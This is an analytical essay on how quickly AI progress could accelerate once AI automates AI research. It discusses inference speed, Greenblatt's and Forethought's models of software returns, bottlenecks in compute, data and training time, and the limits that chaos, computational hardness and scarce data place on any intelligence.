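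Models can also write much faster on specialised chips. In August 2025 the chip company Cerebras advertised about 3,000 tokens a second for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Cerebras puts the memory and the arithmetic on the same very large chip, so the parameters only have to move a short distance. It also helps that the model has only about five billion active parameters, far fewer than the one in the example above.

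These figures exaggerate how fast models think. A model may write thousands of tokens to solve a problem that a person solves with a few unspoken thoughts. When Greenblatt estimates how fast future AI researchers would work, he counts their raw speed as only five times a human's.

A model can read quickly because the whole text already exists, so the chips can process many tokens at once. When it writes, each token depends on the ones before it. Dividing the work among more chips helps only up to a point, because the chips have to exchange results about twice in every layer of the network. If each exchange takes five microseconds, the exchanges in a 60-layer model add 0.6 milliseconds to every token. The model could then write at most about 1,700 tokens a second, no matter how many chips it used.

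Speculative decoding avoids part of this delay. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, as it does when processing input text. This works well when the next words are easy to predict, but it saves little time on difficult passages, where the small model is often wrong.

The design of today's models also limits how much reasoning they can do before they write a token. Greenblatt gives the example of a model with 60 layers. If the last layer produces an insight while the model processes one token, the early layers cannot use it when they process the next one. The model has to write the idea down first, which partly explains why reasoning models produce so much text. A network that fed its later layers back into its earlier ones could reason longer without writing, but it could no longer read many tokens at once.

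Even a small speed advantage can accumulate. Sotala points out that a mind running 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month of thinking every year.

### Experience that every copy shares

A person reading 16 hours a day would need about 130,000 years to read the text Meta used to train LLaMA-3 8B. A training run takes only weeks or months because thousands of chips process different parts of the text at the same time. Each group of chips calculates how the model's parameters should change based on the text it has just processed. The system then averages these changes and applies the result to every copy of the model. A thousand people could read a thousand different books in a week, but each would know only one of them. AI training combines what is learned from all the text in a single model, and every later copy starts with that knowledge. AlphaZero learned from its 44 million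 practice games in the same way.

This pooling mostly stops when a company releases a model, because the parameters then normally stay fixed. A copy that learns something on the job can leave notes for other copies, and the company can use records of the copy's work to train the next version. In 2025 Cursor, which makes programming tools, described retraining the model that suggests a programmer's next edit several times a day, based on which suggestions users had accepted. Suggesting edits is a narrow task with an immediate sign of success, which most jobs lack.

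Patel imagines a company whose central model continually sends out specialised copies and absorbs what they learn. Part of this is already possible. In *Model soups* (2022), Wortsman and colleagues gave several models with the same starting parameters different further training, and found that averaging their parameters often produced a model that did better than the best of them. But these models were all trained on the same task. Nobody has shown that a company could combine thousands of copies with years of experience in different jobs without losing much of what they had learned.

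Copies could share their internal states as well as text. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, while the internal state of a model like Llama 3 70B at a single layer takes up about 131,000 bits. Identical copies can read each other's states directly because they represent ideas the same way. Sotala attributes many human misunderstandings to people connecting the same words to different concepts, which identical copies would largely avoid.

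Companies already use a simple form of this. They process a long document once, save the model's record of it, and start many conversations from that record, so each copy begins as if it had just read the document. Using internal states instead of words for thinking or conversation is still experimental. Greenblatt said research on this, such as Meta's Coconut, had produced fairly weak results so far. Patel also suggests that copies may do better if they keep communicating in separate tokens, because fitting a thought into tokens forces them to compress it into a real insight. Those tokens would not have to belong to a human language.

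### A millionfold gain in software

Greenblatt has tried to convert future software progress into the number, speed and ability of AI workers. He starts from the point when AI can do all the work of an AI company's researchers. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he assumes a training run of 1e28 to 1e29 FLOP, after which the company's chips could do the work of about 100 million people. He reduces this to one million because matching the best researchers would take much more computation per worker.

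He then exchanges some of those workers for speed. The AI systems would produce output five times as fast as people and work three times as many hours. Handing easier work to a smaller, faster model would double their output, and better coordination would double it again. Multiplying these factors gives 60, which he rounds down to 50. The million workers become 20,000 that each work 50 times as fast as a person.

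Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (June 2025), also by Greenblatt, guesses what each tenfold gain in effective compute from better software would add. The company could run three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast. Each would also improve its rank within its profession by a factor of 20, like a person who goes from the 2,000th best software engineer in the world to the 100th best. His median guess is that software would gain about six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million, in the first year after full automation:

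| | At full automation | After a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50x | 200x |
| Total work, in people at normal speed | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Ability in AI research | About the tenth best person | The best person from 10 million Earths |

The last entry extends the ranking past the best living person. Choosing the best researcher from ten Earths instead of one is another tenfold improvement in rank. Greenblatt doubts that rank is the right measure so far above the human range, and prefers to measure distance from the average in standard deviations. He estimates a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute, based partly on exam results. GPT-4 scored 1.2 standard deviations higher than GPT-3.5 on the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, but only 0.5 higher on the SAT. By his estimate,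 a millionfold increase in effective compute would take AI from just below the best people to about six standard deviations above them.

The evidence for this is thin, and Redwood Research calls the post more speculative than Greenblatt's usual work. The exam results cover only the human range, so they don't show how ability would grow beyond it. The total also depends heavily on how he converts the gain in effective compute into a number of workers. In the interview, he mentions estimates that ten times as much effective compute is worth 100 times as many workers. At that rate, a millionfold gain would turn 20,000 workers into 20 quadrillion. Greenblatt thinks that number is misleading and expects something closer to one or two billion workers who are much more intelligent than people.

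### What large numbers of agents have done so far

Anthropic has run roughly 30,000 AI agents at the same time, more than the 20,000 in Greenblatt's starting point. But he assumes that each of his agents would be about as good as the tenth best AI researcher in the world and work 50 times as fast, and nobody has shown that today's agents can do that.

The port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, shows how fast AI agents can do suitable work. Porting a program means rewriting it for a different programming language or computer system. Under the supervision of one engineer, agents ported 535,496 lines of Bun's code in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day.

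A port is particularly well suited to many agents because the original program already shows what the new one has to do. Different agents can work on different files and compare the behaviour of each finished part with the original. The result is strong evidence that large numbers of fast agents can complete a big engineering project, but weaker evidence that they could decide what to build.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further test on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Two papers are too few to give a failure rate, and newer models may do better. Still, more agents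 of the same kind might only have produced more rejected papers.

### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand times as fast

Some steps of a project can't begin until others are finished. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the most that extra workers can speed up a fixed task:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Here f is the share of the work that can be divided, and n is the number of workers. If 90% of a project can be divided, ten workers finish it 5.3 times as fast as one. A thousand workers finish it only 9.9 times as fast, because the remaining 10% takes as long as before.

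| Share of work that can be divided | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 90% | 5.3x | 9.9x | 10x |
| 99% | 9.2x | 91x | 100x |

Amdahl's law applies to a task of fixed size. Sotala cites the computer scientist John Gustafson's observation that people with more processors usually take on larger problems. A thousand copies might not finish one drug study much sooner than ten, but they could investigate many more drugs. The law also leaves out the time workers spend explaining things to one another and fitting their results together. Copies with shared records should lose less time to this than people do.

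Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of error 20% of the time. If five reviewers make unrelated mistakes, all five will miss it only 0.03% of the time. But if five copies miss it for the same reason, such as a false belief from training, they will all miss it 20% of the time. AI models choose their words partly at random, so a second copy may catch a careless slip, but it is unlikely to correct a false belief that every copy shares. A company could use several different models instead, but it would lose some of the advantages of identical copies.

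Patel thinks a company run by copies of one mind would have an advantage, because its employees would all follow the same plan and have no conflicting goals. For the same reason, a bad plan might meet little resistance. He argues that even very capable AI firms would need an outside test of their decisions, such as whether they make a profit. The results of that test can take years to become clear.

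Faster thinking can shorten the steps that copies can't divide among themselves, but it doesn't shorten experiments. Cells in a laboratory would take just as long to grow, and a training run would take just as long on the same chips. Suppose 80% of a project is thinking and 20% is waiting for results. By Amdahl's formula, thinking 50 times as fast would make the project only 4.6 times as fast. Greenblatt's later speed of 200 times would raise that to just 4.9. Fast researchers could reduce the waiting by planning better experiments, so that they need fewer of them.

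AI researchers expect a similar limit in their own field. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Forethought interviewed five researchers from leading AI companies and asked them to imagine replacing every employee with 30 equally skilled digital copies that each thought 30 times as fast, which would multiply total thinking by 900. They estimated that AI would then progress two to 20 times as fast, with an average estimate of about five times. They expected a shortage of computing power for experiments to be one of the main obstacles.

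## What could stop progress before the ceiling

Once AI can do all the work of AI researchers, every improvement in its software also adds to its capacity for research. But each improvement tends to make the next one harder to find. If the difficulty grows faster than the capacity, progress will slow while software is still far from its ceiling.

### The growth model

The model that Davidson and Houlden built for Forethought starts when AI takes over all AI research, and keeps the number of chips fixed from then on. It has two main equations:

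R = L^α × C^(1−α)

growth rate of S = a × R^λ / S^β

S is the level of software and R is research effort, which combines labour L with experimental compute C. The exponent α sets how much labour matters relative to compute. λ is below 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts. β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find, and a sets the starting speed. AI does all the research, so L grows in proportion to S.

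In this model, software doubles when improvements to it are as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Forethought counts a doubling of training efficiency as about two of these doublings, because a company can use the compute it saves to train a more capable model.

The median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25. If software doubles, labour doubles with it, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^(0.5 × 0.6), or 1.23. The remaining improvements are harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^0.25, or 1.19. Progress is then about 3.5% faster, so the next doubling takes slightly less time.

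The returns to software research, r, compare these two forces:

r = αλ/β = 0.3/0.25 = 1.2

r is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour, the total work done so far, doubles. If r is 1, twice the labour produces software twice as good. That doubles the workforce, which can then double the total labour again in the same time as before, so progress continues at a steady exponential rate. If r is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the last, and if r is below 1, each takes longer.

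If r stayed fixed above 1, software in the equations would become infinitely good in a finite time. To prevent this, Forethought subtracts a constant from r at every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the effective limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1, where progress stops accelerating, a sixth of the way to the limit, measured in doublings. That is after about 1.8 OOMs if the limit is 11 OOMs away, the middle of Forethought's range of 6 to 16.

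The equations also imply little acceleration in the median case after the initial jump from automation. Forethought assumes that, before automation, software was doubling every three months and producing half of all AI progress. A year of overall progress therefore equals eight doublings, and the limit is 88 doublings away. Full automation immediately makes software progress eight times as fast. By arithmetic on the paper's median values, the pace peaks about five months later, about 30% higher than just after automation. The first year brings a little over four years of progress. After about two and a half years, software is improving no faster than it did under human researchers, with about five OOMs of room left.

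Forethought ran many simulations with different values, including an initial speed-up of 2 to 32 times and a starting r of 0.4 to 3.6. In 57% of them, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in 18% at least ten years did. These years are measured at the recent rate of progress from software and compute combined, so three years of progress requires software alone to advance by six years' worth. Forethought says readers should take at most one significant figure seriously.

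The steady fall in r is an assumption, and Forethought says it could easily be wrong in either direction. If r stayed at 1.2 until just before the limit, the pace of progress would rise about 21-fold after the initial jump, instead of 1.3-fold. r could also fall much sooner, for example if many of the remaining improvements require enormous experiments.

### Where the figure of 1.2 comes from

Forethought's estimate of r starts from Epoch AI's data on computer vision and then makes five adjustments:

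| Adjustment | Reason | r |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | Training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times per doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| × 2 | More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| × 1.45 | Developers improve models after the main training | 4 |
| × 0.75 | Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| × 9/16 | Researchers would have no larger machines to design for | 1.7 |
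| − 0.5 | Researchers will have used up easier improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

The starting value is an estimate from data. The factor of 9/16 comes from two estimates of how long efficiency in image recognition took to double, 9 months by one method and 16 months by the other. The other adjustments depend mostly on judgement.

Small changes to these adjustments can change the conclusion. For the first adjustment, experiments with small AI systems suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Forethought says it gives more weight to the experiments and settles on 2. A factor of 1.7 would give a final r of 1.02, almost exactly at the threshold for acceleration.

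Forethought also estimated r by counting only savings in the cost of running AI, not gains in ability. It got a range of 1 to 2 and concluded that r is still fairly likely to exceed 1. But this estimate leaves out the last three adjustments in the table, which together lower r by about 70%. The same reduction would bring the range down to 0.3 to 0.6, and progress would slow from the start.

The final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which implies about a 58% chance that r exceeds 1. If the median were 0.9 and the range equally wide, the chance would be 45%. The estimate therefore gives little reason to expect progress to accelerate rather than slow.

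### Compute for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. In Forethought's formula for research effort, more labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. If labour increases 900-fold, as in Forethought's definition of full automation, the formula gives a 30-fold increase in research effort before any loss from duplicated work.

A more general formula has constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which means that one number sets how easily labour and compute can replace each other:

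effort = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Labour (L) and compute both start at 1 and have equal weight, and ρ is the substitution parameter. When ρ is close to zero, this formula becomes Forethought's with α = 0.5. When ρ is negative, a shortage of one input limits what the other can achieve. For example, if ρ is −0.2 and compute stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks to zero as labour grows without limit, so effort approaches (½)^(−5), or 32. In that case, adding more or faster AI researchers could not raise effort more than 32-fold on the same chips.

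| ρ | Effort with 900 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30x | No limit |
| −0.2 | 10x | 32x |
| −0.5 | 3.7x | 4x |
| −1 | 2x | 2x |

A 30-fold increase would still allow very fast progress for a time. But once effort levels off while ideas keep getting harder to find, progress must slow, even if r looked favourable at the start.

The usual reply is that more labour can get more out of each experiment. Researchers could catch bugs before a run begins, choose experiments more carefully and learn from smaller ones. AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress from April 2025, asked AI researchers how they would manage with a tenth of their compute. They expected to progress only 40% more slowly. According to Forethought, AI 2027 used this and other assumptions to estimate that full automation would make software progress 21 times as fast. But the researchers'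 answers concern a tenfold cut, and full automation would leave each automated researcher with far less than a tenth of the compute that a human researcher has now.

Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. This helps if researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the latest training run, better algorithms don't let a company run more of them, because it uses the saved compute to make both the experiments and the training run more capable. Forethought replies that the largest training runs have grown along with companies' supply of chips, so researchers have never been able to run a growing number of full-scale experiments, and software improved anyway.

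Data from AI companies have not settled the value of ρ. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from how OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and chips as prices changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-authored, describes the attempt as inconclusive. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that the two are good substitutes (ρ of about 0.6). But full-scale experiments became more expensive, and the companies still spent a larger share of their budgets on compute. That suggests that researchers can hardly replace such experiments, which corresponds to a very large negative ρ. The value of −0.2 lies between these results. The data cover only four companies, and Whitfill and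 Wu had to guess much of the spending on research compute.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) goes further and treats compute for experiments as the only input to algorithmic progress. In that model, AI researchers cannot speed up algorithmic progress on fixed hardware. Whitfill et al. consider this plausible and convenient, but the model assumes it, so the model can't serve as evidence against a software-driven acceleration.

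Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that such an acceleration would last for more than one OOM of algorithmic progress. Forethought cites their view but predicts at least several OOMs. If "last" means that progress keeps getting faster, the two views are closer than they sound, because Forethought's median case stops accelerating after 1.8 OOMs, or after one if r starts at 1.1. They differ more on what happens after that, because in Forethought's model software keeps improving quickly for some time.

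### Algorithms that need larger machines

Fixed hardware could also limit progress because some algorithms work well only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gain since 2012 depended on scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to a million adds nothing, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms. AI researchers could therefore improve their algorithms enormously and still have to wait for more chips to benefit.

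Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a less discouraging explanation, that companies expected more compute every year and so had reason to look for algorithms suited to larger machines. If compute stopped growing, their incentive would shift to algorithms suited to the machines they already had. Nobody knows how many such algorithms remain to be found, because few people have needed them.

Forethought says in its 2026 post on data that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute were held constant. That would halve r and could "very plausibly" prevent an explosion. The estimate of r = 1.2 already includes part of this reduction, through the factor of 9/16. If the full halving were applied to that estimate, r would start at 0.6.

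### Data beyond the human level

The same post accepts that much of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from better data. Developers have improved their data by filtering out poor text and paying experts for examples of good work. OpenAI, for instance, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training data. These methods capture skills people already have, so they can't raise the quality of data much above that of the best human work.

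To go further, AI has to produce better examples than any it has learned from. It can think about a problem for a long time and then train its successor to reach the same answer more quickly. It can also set itself hard problems and check the results, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Both methods use compute that could otherwise go to experiments.

AI would also have less training data about its own inventions. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs, and they would learn less about its successor from a few AI-written papers. Models that learn as efficiently as people would need fewer examples, but Forethought expects AI to reach that efficiency only late in the acceleration.

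Forethought argues that data problems would slow every step by about the same proportion, so they would not prevent acceleration. For example, if three successive generations of AI would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months to develop, a data shortage that made each take 50% longer would stretch those times to 18, 13.5 and about 10 months. Each generation would still take less time than the one before. Forethought thinks it unlikely that data problems would make the whole process take more than twice as long.

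The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the delay staying proportionally the same. If good data become harder to produce with every generation, r falls, and a drop of only a sixth, from 1.2 to 1, would end the acceleration. Forethought's evidence for a small effect is that data in many fields are already close to the best human work, and progress has not obviously slowed. This is weak evidence about data far above that level, which nobody has yet had to produce on a large scale.

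A lack of data could matter more before the acceleration begins. AI can learn from plenty of examples of code, but few of how a good researcher decides which idea to pursue. Forethought thinks this shortage could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

AI could also become much better at AI research than at other work. Forethought expects more efficient learning methods to solve this problem, because a method that works in one field usually works in others. For each job, 1,000 people could supply more than 300 years of experience by recording their work for four months. But companies may refuse to share these records, because their know-how often gives them an advantage over competitors.

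### The time it takes to train a model

Training a new model from scratch can take months. In Forethought's median case, software at first doubles about every 11 days. A model that took three months to train would be eight doublings out of date when it was finished.

A company can keep training time from slowing progress by using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training instead of making the model more capable. In a variant of Forethought's model, training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, which uses up one doubling of software efficiency. If the pace would otherwise double after five doublings of efficiency, it now doubles after six.

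Including retraining hardly changes the results. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one is 57% with retraining and 56% without it, and the chance of fitting ten years into one is 19% with it and 17% without it. Retraining does not lower the chances, because when progress slows, the company can let training take longer again and put the savings into better models.

However, the variant covers only changes in pace after AI has taken over the research. The larger question is whether training could keep up with the initial eightfold jump. Forethought says its estimate of the jump already allows for retraining, so the answer depends on the same surveys and guesses as the estimate.

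In a second variant, AI speeds up research gradually over five years. Earlier systems find some of the easier improvements before full automation, which should make the later acceleration smaller. But the variant starts further from the limit and with a higher r, because less of the progress has already happened. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rises from 17% to 32%, while the chance for three years barely changes, so the ten-year figure is much more sensitive to the model's assumptions.

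### A model based on research judgement

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), an update by the forecasters behind AI 2027, puts less emphasis on algorithmic efficiency and more on "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions, select experiments and learn from the results. In this model, faster coding soon stops helping because the company runs short of compute for experiments, but better taste continues to help because it gets more value from each experiment.

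Whether progress accelerates depends on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The forecasters test this by simulating how long AI takes to double the speed of research, and then to double it again, if only taste improves. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so if the first took one month, the tenth would take about five. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, while Forethought's range implies a 58% chance that progress initially accelerates. The two tests are not identical, but both are about whether software alone can produce accelerating progress.

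The two models also treat limits differently. In Forethought's model, the distance to the ceiling determines how quickly r falls, so even a distant ceiling affects the pace from the start. The AI Futures model also levels off at "the limits of intelligence", but its forecasters report that these limits usually have little effect on how long AI takes to reach superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best people by twice as much as the best people exceed a typical professional, in nearly every kind of thinking. They leave the limits out when they calculate whether doublings get faster.

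Compute keeps growing in the AI Futures model, so AI can still reach superintelligence later if software progress slows. With settings chosen by Eli, one of the forecasters, the model gives a 26% chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and 43% within three years. He raises his own estimates to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will also speed up chip design and production. Daniel, another forecaster, trusts the model less on the speed of this transition than on when AI will first automate coding.

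### Money and permission to build

Continued growth in compute would ease several of these bottlenecks, but it requires money, electricity and public consent. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second feedback loop, in which better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips. That loop could sustain acceleration even if software alone could not, though it would be slower. It could also fail if spending on AI grew faster than the economy that funds it.

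Local opposition already affects data-centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects worth $85 billion were cancelled over three years.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback with data from today's AI companies, using Epoch AI's index of general capability. They multiply three quantities, and progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or compute if the product exceeded 1:

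1. **The return to research.** Software efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so they put this at 1.
2. **The effect of efficiency on capability.** A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, which gives a value of 6.5.
3. **The effect of capability on research.** This is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. Nobody has measured it directly.

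The third quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Each one-point gain on the index requires about 15% more efficiency, so it has to make AI research at least that much more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the test if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because engineers' work is only one part of research. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains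 of only 1.4 to 2 times.

The threshold is as uncertain as the 9%. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, Ho's best guess, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold drops to roughly 7%, low enough for the engineers' answers to pass the test. If efficiency improves only 1.5-fold a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for small training runs, the threshold is over 40%. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

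An average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the latest points probably add more to research than earlier ones did. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation suggests that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but they don't rule this out for the near future.

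The speed of progress alone doesn't show whether AI self-improvement is sustaining itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares self-improvement to an epidemic with a reproduction number. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to more improvement in the next generation of AI, and if it is below 1, to less. The number can rise above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1, for instance because companies are buying more chips.

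Even if the loop starts to sustain itself, it may not last long. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at some parts of AI research than others, especially those where it can check results quickly. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only one of two processes that each use half the training compute, the total compute can fall by no more than half. After a burst of rapid progress, any further gain would depend on the other process.

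## How much better than humans any intelligence could do

Noughts and crosses ends in a draw when both sides play perfectly, and most people can learn to do that in an afternoon. No intelligence can force a win against a careful child, and software could become a million times as efficient without getting better results on a task like this. More important tasks can also have ceilings, because the future is partly unpredictable, the best answer takes too much computation to find, or nobody has the necessary information.

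### Chaos and the weather

In a chaotic system, small errors grow until they make the forecast useless, even if the forecaster knows the rules perfectly. A simple example is to take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by ten and drop the whole-number part. From 0.271828 this gives 0.71828, then 0.1828, and so on. Each step removes the leading digit, so someone who knows only the first six digits can predict nothing after six steps. Measuring the starting number a million times as precisely extends the forecast by only six steps.

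Errors in weather forecasts grow more slowly. If they double every two days, which is roughly what weather models suggest, each extra day of useful forecast needs starting data about 1.4 times as precise:

extra days = 2 × log2(gain in precision)

| Gain in precision | Extra days of forecast |
|---|---|
| 2x | 2 |
| 10x | 6.6 |
| 1,000x | 20 |
| 1,000,000x | 40 |

Even this is too hopeful. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from features 1,000 kilometres across to features twice that size, and that each halving of size cuts the time to 63%, as in ordinary turbulence. The times for that size and all smaller ones then add up to only 13.5 days, however tiny the first error was. Measuring everything down to about a kilometre would already bring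 forecasts within three hours of that limit. These numbers are only illustrative, but the total is close to the usual estimate. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that weather forecasts become random at about 15 days.

AI has made forecasts within this limit more accurate, with less computing power. Google DeepMind's GenCast, from 2024, was trained on about 40 years of weather data and produces a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on a single chip. It beat the European weather centre's leading system on 97% of 1,320 measures. But it still needs a description of today's weather, which comes from conventional observations and physics-based models.

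The two-week limit on weather forecasting is less settled than it was. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting data of GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, to bring its forecasts closer to what had happened. The adjusted forecasts had 86% less error at ten days and kept some skill beyond 30 days, but making the adjustments required knowing the later weather. The same starting data helped a second AI model far less, so some of the adjustments probably made up for GraphCast's own faults. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that an AI weather model failed to reproduce the fast growth of very small errors, so such models may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

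Chaos limits planning less than it limits forecasting. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris in 60 days, but an insurer needs only the average, and a ship's captain can change course when the forecast changes.

### Problems too hard to solve exactly

Some answers, like the key to a cipher, follow from information we already have but take too much work to find. Suppose a planner must choose the best combination of projects from a list, and the only method is to check every combination. Each project added to the list doubles the number of combinations. A computer that can handle 40 projects, or about a trillion combinations, could handle 60 if its software became a million times as efficient, because 2^20 is about a million. All 12 orders of magnitude in Forethought's estimate would raise the limit only to about 80 projects.

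The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Twenty cities have about 6e16 possible round trips. If a program that checks every trip could check a million times as many with the same effort, it could handle only 24 cities. In *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a pseudonymous computer scientist writes that a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the lifespan of the universe.

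Checking every possible route in a travelling salesman problem takes too long when there are many points, but good programs can rule out enormous groups of routes at once. In 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points and proved that no shorter one exists. The worst cases may still take exponential time, though nobody has proved this, and the cases people meet in practice are often much easier. Similarly, simplified versions of the general protein folding problem are as hard as the travelling salesman problem, yet AlphaFold predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well, perhaps because evolution favoured proteins that fold reliably.

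An approximate answer to a computationally hard problem is usually good enough. For example, researchers have found a route through 1.9 million cities and towns around the world that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. Even a superintelligence could not shorten the trip by more than that, so people using computers are already near the limit on this problem.

Breaking a cipher is different, because a nearly correct key is useless. For many problems between these extremes, such as designing a drug or a chip, nobody knows how far today's best answer is from the best possible one.

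### What a falling apple can reveal

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story about how much a great intelligence could learn from little data. People receive a message from the stars at one bit per second. After five hours they notice that it almost repeats itself from the 16,385th bit. Neighbouring groups of 32 bits are alike, and so are groups 512 places apart, so they infer that the message is a picture with rows 512 groups long. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently compared with what is possible.

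In the most disputed passage of *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would consider general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* challenges this claim in detail.

The apple's motion contains little information. At 30 frames a second, an apple that starts from rest has fallen about half a centimetre by the second frame and 2.2 centimetres by the third. Any three positions fit some constant acceleration, so the fourth frame is the first that could contradict constant acceleration. Relativity would change the distance by less than a billionth, which is less than the width of an atom and too small for any camera to detect. Newton's theory is also much shorter to write down. Yudkowsky accepted that Newton's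 theory might look more likely, and claimed only that Einstein's would be under consideration. That is easier for a mind that can go through a great many theories, but considering a theory is a long way from knowing that it is the true one.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* objects that any data support only so many conclusions. If someone has three siblings and tells you the sex of two, no intelligence can work out the sex of the third. It also objects that reaching even the conclusions the data do support takes many steps, each building on earlier knowledge. A mind can skip steps only if it, or whoever designed it, has already learned something that makes them unnecessary. The post still considers superintelligence possible, but predicts that training it will be slow.

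These objections are strong against a mind that starts with no knowledge, but much weaker against Yudkowsky's decoders, who know all of human mathematics, or an AI system that has read most published science. The history of general relativity gives Yudkowsky some support. Urbain Le Verrier reported in 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. This went unexplained for 56 years, until general relativity accounted for it without any new observations. Other published results may also be explainable without new observations, though nobody knows how many.

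A more intelligent scientist can choose better experiments when data are missing, but still has to run them. If there are a million possible explanations, only one of them right, and each experiment gives a yes or no, testing the explanations one at a time takes about 500,000 experiments on average. A scientist who can design each experiment to rule out half of the remaining explanations needs only 20, a 25,000-fold improvement. No intelligence could reliably find the right explanation with fewer.

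In medicine, the minimum amount of data needed can be large. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial needs about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A researcher who understood the body well enough might predict the harm, but that understanding would have to come from other experiments.

### Forecasting world events

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that forecasting and persuasion both involve a lot of unavoidable error, and that people are already close to the limit in both. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic counts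 both among their predictions that have already failed or soon will.

The forecasting prediction looked weaker after 5 September 2026, when an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Metaculus is a website where people forecast events. The cup drew hundreds of entrants, who estimated things such as the price of Brent crude and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. AI systems came first, second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

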